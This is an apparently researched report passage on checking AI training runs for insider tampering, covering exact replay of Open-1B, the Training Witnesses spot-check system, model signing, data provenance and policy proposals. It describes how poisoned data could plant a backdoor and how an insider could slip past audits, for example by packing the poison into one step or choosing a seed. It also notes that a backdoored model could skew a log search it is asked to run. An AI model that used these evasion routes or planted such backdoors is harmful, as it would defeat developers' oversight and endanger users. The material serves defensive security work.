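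The guarantee also fails if the providers tamper in the same way, because their results will match and no dispute will start. Arun and colleagues warn against choosing providers that share a data centre. Two honest providers will also agree if the client gives both the same poisoned dataset, just as rebuilds of XZ Utils from the tampered tarball would match each other.

In 2025 RepOps worked only when each provider used a single GPU and 32-bit arithmetic, but developers train large models on thousands of GPUs and usually with fewer bits. Those GPUs combine their results by adding numbers together, and the order of those additions has to be fixed too. Arun's team left this to future work, and several of its members later helped to train Open-1B on a cluster using an extension of the approach.

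## 2026: training runs that outsiders can replay or spot-check

In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, along with its training data, its checkpoints and a program for repeating any step of its pretraining. Anyone can use one ordinary computer to redo a step that originally ran across 48 data-centre GPUs, and the result should match to the last bit. Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published the same month, describes a program that runs on the developer's own machines, repeats a random sample of steps during the training run and signs a record of the results.

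An auditor of Open-1B doesn't have to trust Gensyn's cluster, but training took several times as long as usual. Training Witnesses adds at most about a fifth to the training time, but outsiders have to trust the program that writes the record.

### How one computer repeats the work of 48 GPUs

For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended Gensyn's RepOps library from single GPUs to a cluster of six machines with eight GPUs each.

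In each training step, every GPU reads its share of the text and computes a gradient, a list of suggested adjustments to the weights. The cluster then adds the gradients together. In standard software, the order of these additions depends on the layout of the cluster. On the Open-1B cluster, each machine added the gradients of its eight GPUs in numerical order, and the six machines then combined their totals like this:

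```
((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F)
```

Adding totals A through F from left to right could give a different last digit, so the audit program follows the same pairing. The program never has to hold all six totals in memory at once.

RepOps also needs rules for individual calculations. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same.

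A replay must also use the training text in the same order. Gensyn joined its training documents into one long stream and cut it into windows of about 4,100 tokens. The order of the stream depends on the random seed and the lists of files, but not on the number of machines. With the GPUs numbered from 0 to 47, GPU 5 processes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on, while an auditor's computer processes every window in turn.

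Many random-number generators compute each number from the generator's previous state, so the results can depend on how a chip divides the work. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position. The millionth number is therefore the same on a laptop as on a cluster, and both can compute it without first computing the 999,999 before it.

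During the run, each GPU hashed its text, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. Gensyn published hashes for each of the 80,957 steps and a full checkpoint for every hundredth. To check a step, an auditor does the following:

1. Load the last published checkpoint before the step and, if necessary, work forward from there.
2. Rebuild the step's windows of text from the public data.
3. Do the work of the 48 GPUs one after another, adding the gradients in the cluster's order.
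4. Update the weights, hash the result and compare it with the published hash.

Suppose a Gensyn administrator had replaced one training file for a single step and then restored it, as SUNSPOT did with a source file at SolarWinds. An auditor who repeated that step from the public data would get a different hash, even if the administrator had changed only one word. The hashes must match exactly, whereas proof-of-learning allowed a tolerance that could hide a small change.

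Somebody has to repeat that step, though. For most of the run, a step covered 4.7 million tokens. At the speeds Gensyn measured, a single H100, the type of GPU in the cluster, would need about 15 minutes to repeat one step and about 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. A home computer would take far longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps and pool their results. Anyone who relies on the pool has to trust the volunteers or have several of them check each step.

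### The price of exact results

Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens over 29.5 days, 27.8 of them spent on training itself. The table shows how many tokens per second the same model design processed with different software, excluding the overhead of hashing.

| Software | Number format | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PyTorch | 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
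| RepOps | 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, as used for Open-1B | Mostly 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |

The Open-1B setup was 6.8 times slower than standard PyTorch on one machine and about five times slower on six. The gap narrowed because PyTorch lost more of its speed to the cluster's slow network. When both used the 16-bit format, RepOps was 12 times slower on one machine and almost nine times slower on six.

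Hashing took another six seconds per step. With hashing included, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. At PyTorch's speed, the run would have taken about four days. Donaghy and colleagues did the hashing on the machines' CPUs and expect to save nearly all of those six seconds by moving it to the GPUs.

Open-1B's training run used 8-bit numbers to recover some speed, which probably made the model worse. Its final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a PyTorch version with the same design, data and training recipe but 16-bit numbers. This means Open-1B gave the correct next token roughly 18% less probability on average. A 16-bit RepOps run might have avoided most of this gap, but it would have taken about 1.7 times as long.

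Because training was slow, Open-1B was also trained on less text. It averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9. Open-1B demonstrates the method, but few people would choose it for its abilities.

### Training Witnesses: checks during the run

Liu and Sharma were mainly worried about research papers, whose readers can rarely afford to retrain a model to check a claim about its training data. Their system instead has the developer produce a record that readers can check cheaply.

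A recording program runs alongside the training and does the following at every step:

1. It notes a hash of the text and compact fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state.
2. After the step, it notes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from these entries, which decides whether to check the step. In the main tests, it checked 1% of steps.
4. To check a step, it repeats the calculation and compares the fingerprint of the weights, the entire optimizer state and one weight chosen at random.
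5. It signs the entry, which includes a hash of the previous entry, and moves on to a new signing key.

The developer has to commit to a result before learning whether the program will check it. The program also changes its secret after each draw, so a cheating developer cannot try different versions of a step until one goes unchecked.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the fingerprint consists of weighted sums. Suppose a row has two weights, *a* and *b*, and the fingerprint 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. Changing only one weight always changes the sum, so an attacker who wants to preserve it must change both, for example by raising *a* by 4 and lowering *b* by 3. If a row has 20 such sums, the attacker must change at least 21 weights to preserve them all.

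The record also contains short hashes of every passage of text. These let an outsider test whether a particular passage, such as a benchmark question, was in the training data, even if the developer keeps the data private.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For the largest, trained on two GPUs, it added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a four-thousandth of Open-1B's run, which is enough to measure the system's speed but not to establish whether it would keep working through months of training. A verifier can check the finished record on a single processor core.

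### Why the recording program has to be unforgeable

The verifier needs so little computation because the developer's own machines repeat the steps. Liu and Sharma assume the developer may be malicious and may control the training script, data, memory and storage, but cannot copy, imitate or modify the core of the recording program without spoiling the record. To make such tampering difficult, they supply the core as deliberately scrambled code. Their mathematical proofs rely on a stronger method, in which the program proves cryptographically that it ran correctly, but the practical version omits this to save time.

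Liu and Sharma tested the scrambled code by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to reverse-engineer it and forge a record. The model failed after working for eight hours, far less time than the SolarWinds intruders spent studying their target. Liu and Sharma call the test a minimal exercise and don't claim that the code is completely secure.

Their threat model gives the attacker an ordinary user's privileges on the machine. A cluster administrator normally has more, including control of the operating system that the recording program runs on. If an administrator forged the record, it would look as sound as a valid signature from a compromised build server. A witness record therefore resembles build provenance with a few rebuilds added, all run on the builder's own machine, whereas Open-1B lets someone else do the rebuilding.

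### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose a verifier checks each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. A tampered step escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If someone has tampered with *k* steps, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Tampered steps | Verifier checks 1% of steps | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
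| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Spot checks are good at catching tampering that continues through much of a training run but bad at catching a single tampered step. To have a 95% chance of catching that step, the verifier would have to check 95% of the run.

Replaying part of a training run can reveal tampering only if that part includes the tampered step. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that later steps can be correct calculations from the altered weights. A verifier who repeats only those steps will find nothing wrong, even though the damage may last until the end of training.

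An insider who knew this would put as much tampering as possible into one step. The 250 poisoned documents from Souly's experiments would fill less than a tenth of one Open-1B step. If 1% of steps are checked, an insider who put one document in each of 250 steps would have a 92% chance of being caught, compared with 1% if all the documents went into one step. The model might not learn the backdoor from a single step, or might forget it later. Liu and Sharma reported near-certain detection of effective amounts of poison, but they had spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch.

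The simple formula also assumes that a check always recognises a tampered step. Liu and Sharma prove a weaker bound, because an attacker might alter the weights in a way that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The check would then depend on the one weight it compares at random. If the attacker has changed a share *c* of the weights at each tampered step, the guaranteed chance of detection is only:

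```
1 − (1 − p × c)^k
```

If 1% of steps are checked and an attacker tampers with 300 steps, changing 1% of the weights each time, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 3%, compared with 95% from the simple formula. For very small changes, it is close to zero.

This worst case requires the attacker to leave the optimizer state exactly as an honest step would have left it, because the program compares the entire state. Training on poisoned text would normally change the optimizer state too, and then the simple formula applies. The weaker bound matters for an attacker who edits the weights directly. Liu and Sharma searched for such edits on a 100-million-weight model, using an optimizer that took into account how the fingerprint worked, and every altered model they plotted failed the fingerprint check. This result is encouraging, but it comes from an experiment on a small model and is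 not a proof.

A dishonest developer could also repeat the run until the random checks missed every tampered step. With 300 tampered steps and 1% of steps checked, this would take about 20 runs on average. Liu and Sharma's rules therefore require the verifier to register each attempt in advance and to count an abandoned run as a failure.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) use the same formula with the roles reversed. If someone has invented a fifth of a training run and the verifier repeats ten randomly chosen segments, the chance that at least one of them is invented is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Their measurements roughly matched the formula, though only on models with at most 500,000 weights. They also tried to identify invented runs from gradient statistics, without repeating any training, but this failed whenever the forger had copied the statistics from a genuine run.

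### Larger models, but only for fine-tuning

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues applied exact replay to much larger models than Open-1B. They considered how a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model could check the work. They repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched exactly. However, each run lasted only 300 steps and trained a small add-on to the model, and the replay needed the same type of GPU and the same software as the original. For a 7-billion-weight model, the deterministic calculations and record-keeping added 13% to 50% to the training time, depending on text length.

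In a trial on a model with 7 billion weights, researchers planted two false reports and one skipped update in a run of 100 steps. The auditor sampled ten steps to check and stopped at step 35, where the provider had reported no change in the weights but the replay showed one. By then the auditor had repeated 34 steps, because each check starts from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took about 145 seconds, 40% of the time spent on training.

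Xia and colleagues also tried to shorten the audit by concentrating on steps where the reported loss or the change in the weights was unusual. On a smaller model, this cut the audit time by 49% or 67% when someone had quadrupled the size of the adjustments at five or ten steps. When someone had skipped five updates, which hardly showed in the reports, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. They set the number of checks knowing which attack they were looking for, which a real auditor wouldn't know. An insider planting a backdoor would try to make the altered steps look ordinary, so an auditor has good reason to keep most checks random.

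### What an exact match leaves open

Replay cannot identify harmful data that the developer declared. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mainly on the quality filters that the collections' makers had already applied. If the model learns something harmful from one of those documents, every auditor will reproduce the harm exactly, just as rebuilding XZ Utils from the tampered tarball reproduces the backdoor.

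An audit can establish which documents a model was trained on, but not what the model learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an audit lets someone be certain which biases a model may have.

A match also does not show that the developer chose the random seed fairly. The seed 42 determines Open-1B's starting weights and the order of its text. A developer could privately try many seeds and publish the one that produced some behaviour it wanted, and a replay would still match. Gensyn probably did not search for 42, because programmers often use it as a default. A more convincing method would be to publish the dataset first and then take the seed from a public source of random numbers. Xia and colleagues' full design already uses such a source to choose which steps to audit.

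Training Witnesses has a similar gap at the start of a run, because it allows developers to begin with an existing model. A backdoor in that model's weights could carry over into the new model, and the training record would still be valid. Liu and Sharma assume that a verifier who has the starting weights would notice anything hidden in them, but a backdoor could escape notice.

The audit software is another weak point. Gensyn released its training code and audit program, but Donaghy and colleagues describe the RepOps library as proprietary. If someone at Gensyn had hidden code in RepOps that altered the training under certain conditions, the cluster and every auditor would compute the same altered weights, and the hashes would match. Ken Thompson's compiler defeated repeated builds in the same way. Another team could address this by writing its own library to the same rules, much as David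 Wheeler used a second compiler. The team would need a complete description of the rules. Because they fix the order and rounding of every calculation, the new library should produce the same bits.

Training Witnesses makes this problem harder to solve, because scrambling the recording program to stop developers from forging records also stops auditors from reading the program.

### Post-training and the largest models

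Gensyn's audit covers only pretraining, and Liu and Sharma also ran their main tests on pretraining. Neither team tested reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the answers and another trains the model. *Detent* (2026) notes that the two programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens, though several groups have made the probabilities match exactly.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company found that a model's answers vary mainly because the software processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. Its corrected software gave identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs, though it took about 60% longer in a speed test. It then made a complete reinforcement-learning run reproducible. Auditing such a run would also require a record of everything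 that came from outside the model, such as web pages, the output of other programs and human ratings.

For the most capable models, the main obstacle is the slowdown. At Open-1B's rate, a run that normally takes three months would take 15 to 20 months on the same machines. In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues judged that exact verification had worked for models of about a billion weights but was not yet efficient enough for frontier models. *OVIG* (2026) likewise describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in heavily optimised training systems. It proposes comparing gradients between different chips and allowing for differences that arise without tampering, which would avoid the slow arithmetic but bring back a tolerance.

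Much of the overhead may come from requiring different types of chip to give the same result. Xia and colleagues, whose method needed matching hardware, reported at most 50% overhead for a 7-billion-weight model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic calculations in pretraining, post-training and everyday use, with minimal loss of speed. DeepSeek did this to help with debugging and to keep the stages consistent. A developer with similar software could have a separate team repeat training steps on the same type of chip. Outsiders cannot do this for DeepSeek-V4, because the company published the weights but not the training data.

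## What an AI developer could adopt, and which insiders it would stop

Few developers could replay a frontier model's training today, but any developer could sign the weights, record the data and require two people to approve each change. These measures come from software development and cost far less than a second training run, but each would stop only some insiders.

### Signing the weights

Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer developed a free model-signing library with the software-security foundation OpenSSF. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group whose contributors include staff at Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, explains how it works:

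1. The developer's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights and settings. It can hash very large files in pieces to save time.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the list, using either a temporary Sigstore key or the company's own long-term key.
3. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

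Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF also describes an experiment with Kaggle, a site where people share models, that tied each signed model to its author's identity. A user could then tell a genuine Meta model from one an impostor had uploaded.

The coalition recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could still alter it in between. Neither signature would reveal tampering that happened before training ended. Google acknowledges that signing lets users trust a model only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

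The coalition's guide wrongly cites SolarWinds as a case of a leaked signing key. The company's normal process signed the tampered update, and would also have signed it with the short-lived keys that the guide describes as an emerging standard.

Developers can also sign statements about how they trained a model or how it scored on a test. The coalition writes all such claims in the form "as attested by identity A", which makes clear that users are relying on A. If A turns out to have lied, users can stop trusting A, but by then they may have been running the model for months.

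### Recording what went into the run

In 2023 Google proposed treating model training as a software build and argued that SLSA, the specification for signed build records, needed no special extensions to cover it. But Google's first tools offered only experimental support for smaller models, and the existing build services suited only training that did not need GPUs.

Chaudhuri and colleagues explained the difficulty a year later. SLSA's highest build level requires isolation, which software services often achieve with a sandbox, a sealed environment for the build. A training run is hard to seal off because it may last for weeks, move between several systems and need specialised chips. Chuvakin's October 2025 article for Google Cloud, *Same same but also different*, still listed the length and cost of training among the obstacles.

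Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to record which data a run used:

- The training software can log each dataset it loads, but the log will omit anything that an engineer loads by another route.
- The storage system can log every file that anyone opens. This covers everything, but it is often hard to work out which entries belong to which model.
- A sandbox can block every file that is not on an approved list. This gives the strongest protection, but only if the company makes every team use it.

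In 2024 Google was exploring the second method. It has an advantage against insiders because the people who run the storage system don't have to be the people who train the model.

A record of the files that a run opened is useful only if someone can compare it with a list of what the run should have used. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends keeping such a list, or data manifest. An entry for a company training a coding assistant might look like this:

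| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Source and version | Public code collection, version 3 |
| Hash | SHA-256 hash of the file |
| Size | 2.1 billion tokens |
| Share of the training mix | 5% |
| Processing | Duplicates removed, filter version 12 |
| Approved by | One data engineer and one reviewer |

The last row is an addition based on Banerjee and Aarne, who want more than one person to authorise any change to a dataset. Each source's share of the training mix needs the same protection as the data, because an insider who raised one source's share from 5% to 15% could change what the model learns without altering any document.

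The manifest can help only if the training software checks each file's hash every time it reads the file, not just at the start of the run.

Banerjee and Aarne would also like a record of the weights at every training step, but they expect it to take too much storage. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Saving only a hash of the weights at each step would take about 3 megabytes, and adding a full checkpoint every thousand steps would take another 200 terabytes. Open-1B showed that hashes and periodic checkpoints are enough for replay.

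### Approvals, logs and separate jobs

Google built an internal system called Binary Authorization for Borg to stop any one person from changing the software that runs its services. The system runs a program only if several people have reviewed its code and an approved build service has produced it. Chaudhuri and colleagues say Google designed it with insiders in mind, because a larger organisation is more likely to include someone malicious. The system also limits what an intruder can do with one employee's computer.

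For AI, the coalition recommends that two people review the code that defines a model. It warns against the common and convenient practice of letting researchers bring unreviewed code from their own machines into a production training run.

The coalition describes an insider who alters the latest checkpoint and then forces the training run to restart from it. The training software can prevent this by signing each checkpoint when it saves it and verifying the signature before loading it. The signing library supports this, but in 2024 Google left checkpoint signing off by default because checkpoints are so large that signing them could delay training.

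Logs of these actions should go to storage that nobody can edit, as SolarWinds' build logs now do. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known harmful examples in the data now and then. If the filter lets one through, someone may have weakened it.

All these measures are stronger if different people choose the data, run the training, hold the signing authority and check the results. An engineer who does all four jobs can approve their own work. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the data filters among several teams, so that no single insider knows how to get past all of them. They admit that this slows the work, may make the filters worse and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

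The separation has to be between people, not just accounts. At LiteLLM, one attacker used two stolen identities to start and approve a malicious release. Switching off the approval rule must also require a second person's consent.

### Theft and tampering

Developers' security plans often focus on preventing theft of the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping the weights and data secret, from integrity. They note that the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for preventing weight theft, but that nobody has published an equivalent for tampering.

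Some measures, such as giving fewer people access to the cluster, help prevent both theft of the weights and tampering with training, while others help with only one. A limit on how much data can leave the cluster would make it hard to steal a 2-terabyte file of weights, but it would not stop an engineer from adding 250 documents to the training data. A company that publishes its weights no longer has to worry about their theft, but its users still have to worry about tampering.

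Checking for tampering can also increase the risk of theft, because auditors need access to the data and checkpoints, and each additional person with access could steal them.

### What Anthropic says about its own insiders

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) states that the company's security aim is to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. For the protections already in place, however, it specifies only the aim of stopping most attackers from stealing the weights. Its main measures against manipulation of training are goals for 2027.

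By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It says this is partly to ensure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated its training. By 1 July it aims to make its systems, including those used for training, much harder to compromise. The records could expose an unusual file change within hours, but if Claude searches them, a backdoor in Claude could affect the search.

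Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless fault. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the prototype is meant to guard against attackers who modify a model after training. The check would expose someone who secretly replaced the approved weights, but not an insider who corrupted the weights during training.

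Anthropic also tried checking a sample of its post-training data for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing.

This is some evidence against crude tampering but weak evidence against a careful insider, because the check covered problems that Claude could recognise, and researchers have poisoned data in ways that a language model could not detect. Sampling can also easily miss small additions, since a 1% sample would contain on average only two or three of 250 poisoned examples.

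None of the roadmap's current goals specifically covers repeating training steps or tampering by executives. Anthropic may still have such checks, since it withholds some details to avoid helping attackers. It shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees, so many people can compare the company's plans with what they see at work. An earlier report by Anthropic (2025) on the risk of sabotage by its models explicitly excluded cases where people's deliberate actions play a central role.

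Google's published description is older but more specific about tools. In 2024, Google was adopting signed records that tie each model to the account that trained it, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights unnoticed. The records did not yet cover the training data.

### Four insiders at one company

Suppose the company training the coding assistant has adopted all the measures above and also has a separate team replay a random 1% of training steps, using data from the approved manifest. Four insiders each want to plant the same backdoor, which makes the assistant write insecure code whenever it works for a particular bank. Each plans to use 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to plant a much simpler backdoor in Souly's experiments.

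| Insider | Signing | Provenance | Replay | Data review | Model testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data engineer adds an undeclared file | Misses it | Catches it if the record lists every file the run opened | Almost certain to catch it | Misses it, because reviewers never see the file | Probably misses it |
| Cluster administrator swaps a file during the run and restores it | Misses it | Misses it if the administrator controls the software that writes the record | Catches it if the team replays an altered step | Misses it, because the approved file is clean | Probably misses it |
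| Research lead gets harmful data approved | Misses it | Misses it, but records who approved the data | Misses it, because the results match | May catch it | Probably misses it |
| Executive directs all the checkers | Misses it | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable unless outsiders run the tests |

Signing the weights would not catch any of the four insiders, because each acts before the company signs. It would catch an insider who replaced the finished model on its way to users.

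Model testing does little better, because the testers would have to guess which bank triggers the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne are more hopeful about methods that examine the weights directly, although an attacker could design a backdoor to evade those too.

Adding a file to the training data is a poor way for a data engineer to tamper with a model if the company orders its data as Gensyn did for Open-1B. One extra file would change the text in a large part of the run, so replaying even 1% of the run would almost certainly include an affected step.

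A cleverer engineer would put the documents into an approved file before anyone computed its hash. The declared file would then already be poisoned, so every later hash and replay would match. The company could catch this by having a second team rerun the recorded filters on the original downloads and compare the results. This is an ordinary reproducible build, and it takes far less compute than repeating the training.

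The cluster administrator could probably escape detection by a 1% replay by putting all the documents into one step. They might also disable the software that checks each file's hash, if it runs on machines they control. A log kept by the storage team could still show that someone had changed the file and then restored it.

The research lead breaks no technical rule, so data review is the main hope of stopping them. Review works better if someone other than the research lead chooses the reviewer and the reviewer knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to search for data that teaches one particular harm, such as writing insecure code, than for poisoned data in general, but they list both as unsolved problems. If the backdoor is discovered later, the provenance record will show who proposed the data and which other models were trained on it.

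The executive may be able to tamper without touching a file, by telling the data team to accept a dataset, telling the replay team which steps to skip and explaining any mismatch as a hardware fault. Separate teams offer little protection if they all report to the same person. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for such unchecked power.

The executive needs more people to cooperate or fail to ask questions. The company can make tampering harder still by having the checking team report directly to the board and by giving an outsider the hashes of its data and checkpoints as training proceeds. The executive could not then rewrite the records undetected. But if the executive arranged for the harmful data to be in the manifest from the start, it would match the outsider's hashes, so they would not expose it.

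### Who could rebuild a closed model

Zingg and colleagues note that very few organisations could retrain a large model. An independent checker of a closed model could therefore realistically repeat only parts of the training run.

A separate team inside the company could start soonest. It would have the same type of chip as the original team, which makes exact results easier to reproduce, and no secrets would leave the company. SolarWinds took this approach after its attack, with separate credentials for each build environment. The team would need its own administrators and copy of the approved data, or one cluster administrator could tamper with both runs. Replaying 1% of the steps during training, when the starting weights are already in memory, would add roughly 1% to the computation, plus the overhead of making the training deterministic. The team could catch the data engineer and might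 catch the administrator, but the company could not rely on it to resist the executive.

An outside auditor would be harder for an executive to control, but the developer would first object that an audit could expose its data and training methods, which are among its most valuable assets. The auditor would also need its own large cluster or the use of the developer's. An auditor that depends on the developer for fees and access has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

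As a middle option, the auditor could hold the hashes, wait until the company has committed to its results before choosing which steps to check, and watch the internal team replay those steps. The data would stay on the company's machines. To check that those machines were giving correct results, the auditor could repeat a few individual calculations on a separate computer, as the referee does in Gensyn's Verde system.

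Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, covering the evaluators' funding, access and independence. The goal does not specify whether evaluators would see training data or be able to replay any training.

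A government body could demand access that a private auditor has to negotiate, and it could pay for its own cluster. It may also have experience handling secrets and catching foreign agents. But it would become another target for spies, and the government might itself want to influence the model. Customers in other countries would have little reason to trust the body's assurances. A body run by several governments would make it harder for any one government to tamper with a model, though each additional government would increase the developer's worries about secrecy.

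Attested hardware would reduce the need for a person to repeat anything. The chip runs the training in a sealed area that even the machine's administrator should not be able to alter. It hashes the code, data and settings, and signs the results with a key that never leaves the hardware. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, who work for Intel, report in *Building Trust in AI* that a prototype using Intel's chips added 6% to 8% to the running time. They do not say how large the models were. Zingg and colleagues find that attested training has worked only for small models and fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits.

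This method would be most useful against the cluster administrator, because a file they swapped in would have the wrong hash. It would not stop the research lead, because the chip would correctly record that the run used the approved data. It also requires everyone to trust the chip's maker, whose own insiders could build in a flaw. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a study of using such hardware throughout model development as a possible project, but chose two other projects.

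### Recommendations for the US government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies will not solve these problems alone, because most lack the skills to defend against foreign intelligence services. They recommend that the US government take four actions.

The first measure is to pay for staged attacks on AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the training systems, while private specialists would try to poison a model on a separate test cluster. The specialists would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each round, which would show how much protection a company needs to stop them. Because they start with full access, the exercise would also be a reasonable test of defences against insiders. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and might become compulsory for large federal contractors in its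 third year.

The second is for the standards institute NIST to write voluntary security standards that cover tampering as well as theft. The standards would have three levels, based on the attackers they are meant to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Criminal groups, terrorists and disgruntled employees | 10 people and up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
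| 3 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Budget and team size are poor measures of what an insider can do. The research lead in the example needs neither. A company could meet the first level's requirements for ordinary staff while leaving its executives unchecked. A better standard would also specify which jobs the same person may not hold together and who can overrule the checkers.

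Third, Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks. They also want companies to have explicit legal protection for sharing details of data poisoning, which existing antitrust exemptions may not cover. A company that caught an insider could then warn its competitors about the method, though it might keep the incident quiet to protect its reputation.

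The report's fourth recommendation is for government research agencies to hire three programme managers to fund work on detecting compromised models, securing training systems and safely using models that may be compromised. The report mentions independent replay only as a subject for further research. It describes deterministic training that others can audit as promising, partly because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to check them against.

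For organisations that have to use a model before anyone can verify its training, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying from several developers and having the models check one another's work. An insider at one company would then have to get harmful code past a model trained by another. This protection would be weaker if both companies had collected the same poisoned text from the web.
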